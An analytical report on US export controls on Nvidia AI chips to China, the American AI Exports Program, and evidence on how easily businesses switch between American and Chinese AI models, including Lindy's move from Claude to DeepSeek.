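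The US government has changed its policy on AI chip sales to China several times. In October 2022 it barred Nvidia from selling its best chips there, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker ones that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration also blocked the weaker chip then on sale, the H20, by requiring a licence for it. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. On his account, China's control over the supply of magnets led the United States to loosen its chip restrictions.

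Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Its internet regulator also summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied. In December 2025 President Trump offered to let "approved customers" in China buy a better chip, the H200, if the United States received a 25 per cent cut, MeriTalk reported. The H200 has more than six times the H20's computing power. Nvidia shipped the chips through the United States so the government could collect its cut as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

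For months Nvidia sold very few H200 chips in China. By July 2026 Washington had licensed a wider group of Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). The official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Chinese restrictions were a bigger obstacle than American rules. *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they stopped Nvidia from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and that the company took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip.

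In August Beijing began to admit H200s case by case, starting with deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 per cent of the $108 billion in total revenue it had forecast.

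The sales then stopped. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecast no longer included any of these chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive a week earlier in a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He was back by early December and defended licensed sales before Congress.

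Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and American officials began mapping this trade in August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. In November the Commerce Department restricted these rentals. It also required licences for chip shipments to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where it saw a high risk of diversion, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains.

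### Did Chinese developers become dependent?

Chinese developers relied on American chips. AI Frontiers reports that they trained 100 of the 103 Chinese models counted for 2024 on American hardware.

Chinese buyers also went to great lengths to get more American chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates from supply-chain data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is roughly a million chips. By comparison, Nvidia's best quarter of licensed H200 sales came to about 80,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

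Trade statistics provide part of the evidence. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are sent, so a server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports as exports to China. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI servers.

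*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced other restricted chips to purchases by Chinese universities. A congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) said that in December, after earlier denials, Huang acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

This is strong evidence that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, but weaker evidence of lock-in, since the chips are also better. We need to look at companies that have switched away from Nvidia to find out how hard it is.

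Two leading American laboratories now do much of their work on chips other than Nvidia's. Anthropic originally trained Claude on Nvidia chips, but Just Security reports that it has since shifted most of its computing to chips designed by Amazon and Google. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. Both laboratories had advantages that most users lack. Google has been designing AI chips for more than a decade, and Amazon and Google had good reason to help Anthropic adapt because both are investors in it. Their experience shows that a rich laboratory can leave CUDA when it has a good alternative, but the alternative available to Chinese laboratories is worse.

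The Chinese alternative to American AI chips is mainly Huawei's Ascend family. Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by connecting more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips and can outperform an Nvidia system with 72 chips, but uses about four times as much electricity. Ascend's software is also less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which makes training slower and more expensive. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

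DeepSeek has had more success with serving models on Huawei chips. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It also published the code it uses to run the model on those chips. Other companies can now copy that code instead of repeating the work, so switching away from American chips becomes cheaper for small users once a large one has done it.

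More fundamentally, the theory that sales create addiction wrongly assumes that Chinese developers will decide which chips China uses. Many of them would choose Nvidia, but the Chinese government could overrule them, and it did. The government benefits from switching, partly because it protects China against an American cutoff, while companies bear most of the burden. CUDA can make switching harder for engineers without giving the government a reason to reverse its decision.

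### Did American controls cause the switch?

Huang thinks the controls pushed China towards its own chips. He has argued since 2025 that they strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors, and told Congress in December that they could leave Huawei with a protected home market. There is some evidence for this. Before October 2022, China's large technology companies overwhelmingly chose Nvidia, although Huawei and others already sold AI chips. Once Washington had shown it would cut off supplies, even a company with no interest in industrial policy had a reason to prepare a substitute.

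The other explanation is that Beijing would have replaced American chips anyway. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and published targets for self-sufficiency in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, four years before the controls on AI chips. Beijing also restricted the H20 and the H200 after Washington had agreed to allow their sale, even though Chinese companies still wanted them. If it had only been reacting to a shortage, it would have let the chips in.

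But both moves followed American restrictions, which weakens this evidence. In April 2018 the United States briefly banned sales of American parts to ZTE, which nearly ruined the company, so Beijing knew the danger of relying on those parts before Huawei announced Ascend. American controls on AI chips had also been in place for almost three years when Beijing restricted the H20, so its refusal may have been a delayed result of them.

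One way to separate the effect of the export controls from that of China's general industrial policy is to compare AI chips with similar Chinese imports that America never restricted, such as industrial robots. Suppose that after 2022 Chinese suppliers gained 50 percentage points of their home market in AI chips and 35 points in the unrestricted goods. The controls would then explain about 15 of the 50 points, and industrial policy the rest. This estimate might understate the effect of the controls, because a ban on one product makes buyers nervous about relying on imports of others.

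Researchers could also use the dated changes to open-source code to check whether support for Ascend chips grew steadily or jumped after American announcements. The most informative test would be a long period in which both governments let Chinese companies buy whatever chips they wanted. The quarter that ended in October 2026 came closest. Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion of Nvidia chips as soon as Beijing allowed some in, which suggests that its restrictions had reduced sales more than any loss of interest among buyers had.

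The most plausible account is that Beijing would have built an AI chip industry without the controls, but that the controls brought that industry private customers years earlier than it could have won them on quality.

The answer matters for policy because it affects how much the controls achieve. Rhodium Group projected how many times larger computing capacity in the United States would be than the total available to Chinese companies in 2030. It compared a permissive American policy, which lets Chinese companies rent chips through the large American cloud providers, with strict enforcement of controls:

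| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

If controls have no effect on Chinese production, the strict policy gives America a larger lead in both columns. But if strict controls cause Chinese production to grow fast instead of slowly, the choice is between a permissive policy with slow growth and a strict one with fast growth, and America's lead is five times either way. Strict controls could still be worthwhile for the years before 2030, since Rhodium estimates that they would widen the gap in 2027 from six times to twelve.

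Neither explanation supports the claim of lasting dependence. If Beijing was always going to switch, more sales would at best have delayed the switch. If the controls caused it, the dependence lasted only until America used it. Countries that do not see themselves as America's rivals might behave differently, and the American export programme is aimed at them.

### What the export programme offers

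President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, on 23 July 2025, the day he published his AI Action Plan. It told the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages to the department, each of which must include:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
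- AI models
- measures to keep the models secure
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, education or farming

The companies must also name the countries they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the government support they want. The government can offer loans and loan guarantees, invest alongside the companies, insure them against political risk, and pay for feasibility studies. American diplomats promote the packages abroad. Selected packages must still comply with export controls.

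Washington is offering a full-stack package in response to Huawei, which sells complete networks financed with loans. Michael Kratsios also sees the package as a way to keep out rivals. In remarks reported by Kharon, he said it would be "a really, really big problem" if most countries ran on a stack that was not American.

The largest known deals did not go through the programme. The Emirati and American governments announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two months before the order. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. AI Frontiers observed the following month that most deals announced by then were plain hardware sales, often with no public conditions on how the buyer could use the chips.

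Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the programme should serve foreign policy instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Any export subsidy should be judged this way. If the government supports ten packages and eight would have gone ahead without help, taxpayers carry the risk on all ten, but the support gains influence through only two. Wealthy Gulf states were already eager to buy Nvidia chips. A loan would make more difference in a country that can't afford a data centre, but such a country is also a riskier borrower.

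Defenders reply that America should use its position as the main supplier while that position lasts. Fedasiuk supports exporting computing power widely, "just not to China" (*AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, 2026). Huang told a Senate committee in December that the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

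Selling to everyone except China is hard, because chips can be diverted there after delivery. Since the November rule, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order, and banks have paused loans for related projects. The scale of smuggling may justify the rule, but the rule hurts customers in the region where American and Chinese suppliers compete hardest, and it gives those customers a reason to look for a second supplier.

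### American chips running Chinese models

Huang has also claimed that chip exports help America in areas beyond chips. In an interview reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he argued that spreading the American stack lets the rest of the world build "on top of American technology and standards". This would help American models only if buyers of American chips also chose those models.

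Many users of American AI chips choose to run Chinese models. Bresnick reports that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks serve Chinese models on American chips, and Nvidia publishes resources to help customers run them. The same DeepSeek model runs on Huawei's chips in China, so owning either country's chips does not commit the owner to that country's models.

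The Chinese developers gain revenue as well as users from this. Any provider that serves Kimi K3 and has more than $20 million in annual sales must negotiate terms with Moonshot, the company that developed the model.

A lead in chips can work against a lead in models. Nvidia benefits when good models are cheap, because customers then want more chips to run them. It gains as much from a free Chinese model as from a free American one, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose business to both. Chip exports can also leave American model developers short of chips, because foreign buyers compete with them for a limited supply.

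Dean Ball, who drafted Executive Order 14320 as a White House adviser, wrote in November 2025 that America might subsidise data centres abroad only to find them "being used to run models from China or elsewhere", as AI Frontiers reports. He suggested that American model developers should join chip suppliers and data-centre operators in building and running services abroad. OpenAI already has such a scheme, OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to their needs.

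Selling American chips and models as a package could work where the American partner still operates the data centre, since it controls what runs there and can make its own model the default. It would work less well once the customer owns the chips. The American government could make buyers promise not to run Chinese models, but it would struggle to check whether they complied, and a ministry that wants control over its own systems might refuse to sign. A package can therefore introduce users to an American model, but they will keep using it only if it is good value.

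Renting out chips in American data centres would let America keep more control, because the provider could check who its customers are, watch for forbidden uses and cut off access. Governments worried about sovereignty want to avoid that kind of control, so the arrangements that give America the most leverage may attract the fewest countries.

China is also trying to tighten control over its companies' exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce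 ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft would not affect existing copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, wherever they run. But if adopted, it could let the Chinese government delay or refuse some future releases. A bank that adapts its systems to one Chinese model and expects free upgrades would then depend on a licence from Beijing. That would give China some leverage over users who need the newest models. It would also weaken one of the main attractions of Chinese models, that nobody can withdraw them.

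### The years before China can export chips

The best argument for the export programme is that Chinese AI chips are in short supply. Huawei made an estimated 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted, and AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that Huawei was not yet exporting them. Huawei's published plans do not include a chip to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Production also depends on high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory chip that American export controls keep out of China. Even if everything goes to plan, Chinese customers will probably buy the first few years of output, so large exports before about 2030 look unlikely.

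In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Even 3,000 chips would have filled only a small data centre. David Sacks's warning that China would sell Huawei chips and DeepSeek models together was therefore premature about the chips, though the models were already spreading without them.

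For the next few years, a country that wants a large AI data centre will have little choice but to use American chips. Supporters of the programme hope that these buyers will train their engineers on CUDA, write their software for it, and stay with Nvidia when alternatives arrive.

Some exports of American AI chips will probably create lasting dependence, but chips tie buyers to a supplier less than they seem to. A data centre building may last for decades, but its AI chips fall behind within about five years. A government that installs Nvidia chips in 2027 will be choosing their replacements around 2032, when Huawei may well be exporting its own. By then the government will have a building, a power supply and trained staff, most of which are as useful with Huawei's chips as with Nvidia's. Many such data centres will also mainly run models that others have trained, and DeepSeek has already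 moved this kind of work to Huawei's Ascend chips.

While alternatives are scarce, the American government has leverage even over customers who will leave as soon as they can. A buyer refused Nvidia chips in 2027 cannot get equivalent ones from China. But each refusal, and each delay outside the buyer's control, gives that buyer another reason to buy from Huawei when it has chips to sell.

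## How easily users switch between AI models

A government that buys Nvidia chips will probably keep them for about five years, but it can change the model that runs on them at any time. It may not bother to switch, or may find that its software works less well with the new model. Researchers have begun to measure how often users switch models.

### Choices on a marketplace built for switching

OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, records which model handles each request. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The team, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, could see the length, price and timing of requests, but not their text.

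Closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, averaged 70 per cent of weekly tokens. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 per cent, but their share rose from as little as 1.2 per cent to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Two DeepSeek models handled over half of all open-weight tokens in late 2024, but a year later no single model had more than a quarter.

The leading American developers then lost far more ground in 2026. The Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated OpenRouter traffic for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

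| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | The four developers' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, the four developers' traffic nearly tripled, but their share of total traffic fell by 39 percentage points because they accounted for only 17 per cent of the growth. Betamax sales also kept rising for years while Sony's market share fell.

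Much of this growth could come from new uses rather than from users leaving Claude or GPT. A cheap model makes it worthwhile to do jobs that nobody would have paid to do with Claude, such as summarising every email in a company's archive.

Shares of tokens also differ greatly from shares of money. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter data from mid-2025 in which closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones $0.23. At those prices, if a group of developers selling closed models had 23 per cent of the tokens and open models had the rest, the group would collect about 70 per cent of the spending.

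American companies on OpenRouter have moved towards Chinese models too. Quartz (2026) reported that these models handled 4.5 per cent of the companies' tokens in the first half of 2025, but over 30 per cent in every week after 8 February 2026. By July the share was about 60 per cent, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

OpenRouter's customers chose a service designed to make switching between AI models easy. Its data exclude a bank that buys directly from OpenAI under a long contract, or a ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines. The data therefore describe users who face few technical barriers to switching, and who probably switch faster than most businesses would.

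Data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, suggest that most businesses are moving much more slowly. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported that, of the Ramp customers that paid for AI in July 2026, only 6.1 per cent used a paid platform that serves open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated, it added. Ramp's measure may miss companies that use Qwen through an existing AWS account, and it counts customers, whereas the OpenRouter figures count tokens. Even so, the gap between Ramp's 6.1 per cent and OpenRouter's 60 per cent suggests that OpenRouter should not be treated as the whole market.

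### How much users respond to price

Aubakirova and colleagues compared the prices of models with how much people used them. A model that was 10 per cent cheaper was used only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more, which they take as a sign that demand depends little on price. But this compares different models, and the cheapest are often the weakest, so we can't infer from it what would happen if Anthropic halved the price of Claude.

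Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues studied demand more directly in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) and found a stronger response. They estimated that a 10 per cent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 per cent in the short run. If users thought the models were interchangeable and could switch without effort or expense, even a small price cut would draw large numbers of customers from rivals. So either switching takes effort or money, or users see differences between models.

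Fradkin's earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), supports the second explanation. He found that new models on OpenRouter gain users quickly, then level off within weeks. Some releases mainly draw usage from existing models, while others mainly attract new usage, and many applications use several models at once. Model developers can therefore keep customers because their models suit particular jobs, even if switching is easy.

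### Do a model's first users stay?

Aubakirova and colleagues also grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model, and counted how many used it again in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. But about 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Only the group that started with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at its launch in July 2024 kept using that model in large numbers.

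The "glass slipper" effect can keep users with the first model that can do a job no earlier model could. That model fits their needs, as the slipper fitted Cinderella, and they build their software around it. Later models may do the job equally well, but by then these users have little reason to switch.

This is the most direct evidence that being first helps a model keep its users, but it has weaknesses. The researchers could not see what users were doing, so they inferred from high retention that a model had solved a new problem, then used that inference to explain the retention. People who try a model in its first month may also stay simply because they are more committed users.

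The measure also tracks models rather than developers. Someone who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor counts as lost, although Anthropic has kept the customer, so the figures could understate how well developers retain users. On the other hand, some DeepSeek users left, apparently tried alternatives, and came back, which would have been less likely if switching were difficult.

Even if the effect is real, it benefits the first model to do a particular job well, and that model doesn't have to come from the first supplier in the market. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, came out two and a half years after ChatGPT.

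Users can also become attached to a particular version of a model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for open-weight models on the Chinese service AI Ping in the last quarter of 2025. Older versions of Qwen and DeepSeek kept substantial traffic after newer ones came out. A plausible reason is that companies would rather not test a new version after thoroughly testing an old one.

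Users of closed models often can't stay on an old version, because developers retire them. They then have to test a replacement anyway, and can try a rival's model at the same time. Huawei got a similar chance to sell to mobile operators when a new generation of technology forced them to buy new radios.

### How business customers moved

The best-known estimates of business spending come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic. It surveys companies about what they pay for access to models:

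| Estimated share of business spending | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

OpenAI lost almost half its share in two years, even though it had the best-known product and the most users. Menlo has an interest in Anthropic's success, and its samples are small. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) notes that its mid-2025 survey covered 150 technical leaders. But only a very large bias could produce a reversal this large.

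The same mid-2025 survey contains some of the best evidence for lock-in. Only 11 per cent of the companies had changed supplier in the past year. Another 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier, and 23 per cent had changed nothing.

These findings are compatible because spending was growing fast. Menlo estimated that it rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, so more than half of the later sum was new. Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by winning new projects, without persuading many companies to move old ones. Microsoft gained on AWS in the same way. The 11 per cent annual switching rate is much higher than the rate of under 1 per cent that Britain's competition regulator found for cloud providers, but a company could count itself as a switcher in Menlo's survey after a much smaller move.

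### People who use several chatbots

Awan and colleagues surveyed chatbot users in late 2025. Their main analysis covers 237 people, 170 of whom gave complete answers about which products they had used in the past six months. Of these 170, 82.4 per cent had used two or more products and 52.9 per cent had used three or more.

Awan and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that switching costs are negligible. They recruited respondents mostly from technology forums on Reddit and from professional networks, and about 80 per cent used AI every day. They also count respondents as using two products even if they tried the second, say Gemini, only twice in six months. People who use two products can reach a second supplier, but they may still do most of their work with the first, as most customers with two cloud providers do.

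The answers about price are more revealing. The survey asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent:

- 43.5 per cent would keep their plan
- 21.7 per cent would move to a cheaper plan
- 20.3 per cent would switch to a competitor
- 14.5 per cent would stop using AI tools

If they all did this, OpenAI would lose revenue by raising its price. Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month, or $2,000. After the rise, the loyal customers would pay about $1,090. Even if those who chose a cheaper plan still paid $20 each, the total would be about $1,520. Survey respondents often overstate how strongly they would react to a price rise, but locked-in customers would not usually answer like this.

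ChatGPT benefited from arriving first. It was the first AI chatbot for 72 per cent of its users in the survey, and those users rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average. Users who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that a person's first chatbot sets their expectations. Or many of those who started elsewhere may have already had a favourite and used ChatGPT as a backup.

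### Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant that manages email and calendars. It relied heavily on Claude, and its founder, Flo Crivello, told NPR that the company was paying Anthropic more than it spent on salaries (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). In May and June 2026, Lindy moved most of its work to DeepSeek V4 Flash.

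In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Škvorc, an engineer at Lindy, described how the company made the switch. Changing the model's name in the software was easy, but making sure customers would not notice took work.

Lindy first built a large set of tests that replayed real tasks, such as writing an email in the user's style or deciding not to send one. It already knew that such tests were not enough, because an earlier candidate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had passed them but failed when Lindy tried it with a small group of customers. One customer complained that the assistant seemed to have had "brain surgery overnight".

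The engineers then compared DeepSeek with newer Kimi and GLM models. They also tested the same model on several hosting companies' servers and got different scores, perhaps because some hosts ran compressed versions to save money. After choosing DeepSeek, they used an optimisation program to rewrite the assistant's instructions until its scores roughly matched the old system's.

Lindy next switched a small share of users, including its own staff, and increased that share in stages. It monitored the quality of live work and whether customers kept using the product. Measuring continued use requires several weeks of data, because a customer who finds an assistant slightly worse may use it less without complaining.

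Lindy's cost of running AI models fell by about 90 per cent on the work it moved away from Claude. Škvorc says Lindy still uses Claude when a customer chooses it or a task needs a stronger model, although news reports say Lindy moved everything.

Lindy did not publish the cost of the engineers' time. If six engineers spent three months on the move, at $250,000 a year each, it would cost $375,000. Taboga cites savings of several million dollars. At $3 million a year, the move would pay for itself in about six and a half weeks. A company that did the same work to save $30,000 a year would need more than twelve years to recover the cost, so small users may not switch unless much simpler tests are enough for them.

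The move is also easy to reverse. Crivello said he would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. Lindy left even though Anthropic had been one of its first choices and its largest expense.

However, Lindy was unusually well prepared to switch models, because testing them is part of its business and its engineers could change every part of the product. A hospital that bought a finished system from a contractor could not make such changes by itself.

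### Sending each task to a different model

A company can also switch models for only part of its work. In June 2026 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company was "experimenting with" GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7 as the default models for its engineers, who could still choose others. Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low* quotes his post.

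Coinbase's staff reach suppliers' models through a gateway, a program that can choose a model for each task based on difficulty and price, according to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*. For example, it might use an expensive model to plan a software change and a cheaper one to carry it out. Coinbase's spending on AI fell by nearly half while its token use rose. Armstrong listed five measures that contributed, so the cheaper models were not the only cause.

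Once a company has a gateway, it is easy to add another supplier. The company can then move routine work to other suppliers while remaining a customer of the leading developer, and may use that developer's model only for tasks where it is clearly better.

Frequent switching can raise costs, though, because of caching. An assistant working through a long task sends the model much of the same text repeatedly. Suppliers charge less for text they have recently processed, but a different model has to process all of it afresh. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price and makes up 85 per cent of the total, the bill is 23.5 per cent of what it would be without caching. If the repeated share falls to 65 per cent, the bill rises to 41.5 per cent, about 1.8 times as much. Crivello gave almost the same figures for Lindy in The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate*, and said that a drop of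 this size nearly doubles Lindy's costs. Caching is therefore a reason to keep the same model until a task is finished, but not to use it for the next task.

### Where switching costs may be growing

To switch models, Lindy mainly had to rewrite its instructions and test them. Companies that have used AI for longer, and for more complicated work, could lose more by switching.

Users who switch assistants could lose the old assistant's stored memory. They can ask it to list its stored memories, but the list may be incomplete.

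Lindy's product shows that how easily a user can switch models depends on how the software stores its memory. Its newer assistant, Lindy Teammate, keeps its memory in text files that people can read and edit, so Lindy can connect a different model to them. But customers may find it hard to leave Lindy itself, because it holds a year of their team's history. In that case, the lock-in would benefit Lindy as the maker of the application rather than DeepSeek.

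Anthropic and OpenAI also make applications, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Taboga argues that customers increasingly buy a complete service of this kind, including tools, search, support and reliable servers, which a rival cannot match just by releasing a good model. A company that uses Claude Code must give the agent access to its software, limit what the agent may change, and fit it into the company's testing system. The shared Model Context Protocol makes connections to the company's software easier to reuse, but each new agent needs its own passwords and permissions.

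Experience with one developer's AI model can make switching to another's more expensive. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a company adapts one developer's AI model and learns its quirks before a rival developer appears. Suppose adapting any AI model from scratch costs $1 million, but experience reduces the cost of adapting the next version of the familiar one to $400,000. The rival then has to overcome a $600,000 difference. If half of the benefit of experience carries over to the rival's model, adapting that model costs $700,000, and the difference shrinks to $300,000.

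Xu and colleagues show that a developer may charge a low price at first so that customers build up this kind of experience, then earn the money back later. The strategy works less well when experience carries over to other models. Lindy's tests carried over completely because they check the assistant's work regardless of which model did it, but its instructions did not. Crivello says that model families differ more than he expected, and that Lindy spends about $10,000 on tests to adjust its instructions after each major release. Lindy also spends this money when the release is a new version of a familiar model, so only part of the cost is a reason not to switch.

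Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a user's own examples, ties the result to one model. A Japanese insurer that fine-tunes Qwen on its claims records cannot transfer the changed weights to Claude. If it switches, it loses the money spent on computing and the time spent testing, but it keeps the records, which are the most valuable input, and can use them to train another model.

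Security approval may be the slowest step in switching models. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need to know where their data will go, whether they can audit the system, and who is liable if something goes wrong. This review may take a year, even when a rival's model could be ready in a week. Very few suppliers are approved for classified military networks, which the next section covers. A government can shorten the delay by approving a second supplier before it needs one.

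### Does usage data protect the leader?

The claim that an early lead grows by itself depends mainly on the network effect that usage data could create.

Taboga thinks such data give the big American developers a real advantage, and writes that rivals cannot buy the data. But he notes that xAI gained access to programmers' interactions with the coding tool Cursor through an acquisition, so a latecomer with enough money can sometimes catch up.

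If the feedback were strong, the supplier with the most users should have widened its lead. ChatGPT has had the largest consumer audience since 2022, but OpenAI still fell behind Anthropic among businesses. DeepSeek and Moonshot had few foreign users when they first produced models competitive with the leading American ones. Taboga sees no tendency for the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones to widen.

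One reason may be that AI companies don't train on much of the most valuable data. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on what business customers send through their programming interfaces, though the customers can still learn from that data. In the model that Xu and colleagues built, usage makes the company that adapts the AI better at its job but does not change the quality of the underlying AI.

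Rivals may also be able to copy what a leader has learned. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data for Kimi K3. If the accusation is correct, the leader's data were valuable but hard to keep from rivals.

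Taboga argues that distillation works poorly for long tasks because the copy does not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. If the copy departs from what the original model would do at 1 per cent of steps, it will do so at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step tasks. Developers also hide much of their models' reasoning, which makes copying harder. Usage data could therefore matter more as agents take on longer work, especially in programming, where a failed test immediately shows that an answer was wrong. So far, though, changes in market share are hard to reconcile with a strong effect from usage data.

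### Chinese models that anyone can download

Chinese developers lead in downloads of open-weight models. According to Rhodium Group, users downloaded Chinese models more than 2 billion times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, from January to early December 2025. This was 41 per cent of the total, compared with 31 per cent for American models. Rhodium counted downloads only in the first year after a model's release, so its figures leave out continuing demand for older models.

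Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated testing system that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads in a year, even if nobody uses the results. A hosting company may download the same model once and serve it to a million people.

Download counts and token counts can rank developers differently. Alibaba's Qwen models had 1.4 billion downloads in Rhodium's count, almost three times as many as DeepSeek's 484 million. But in the year that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, DeepSeek's open models processed 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, while Qwen models processed 5.6 trillion. Neither measure covers private use on a company's own machines, which may be the most important kind for a government worried about losing access.

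Adapted versions of a model are better evidence that people are building on it. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen. Researchers in Montreal made one of these, AfriqueQwen-14B, by training a Qwen model further on 20 African languages. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* describes China's approach as "soft power as a download" and contrasts it with American models, whose terms of access an American president can change.

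The use of Chinese models gives China some influence. Engineers learn to work with the models, and the models' treatment of political subjects can spread with them. When Crivello asked his company's assistant about Tiananmen, it refused to answer. He has called for a ban on the Chinese models that his company uses, but says he cannot give them up while his competitors have them.

However, downloadable models give China little leverage over users who run their own copies, since it can withhold only future releases. The same can be true when another company hosts the model. Lindy, for example, uses DeepSeek through an American company with servers in the United States, so the American government has more power than the Chinese government to interrupt that service.

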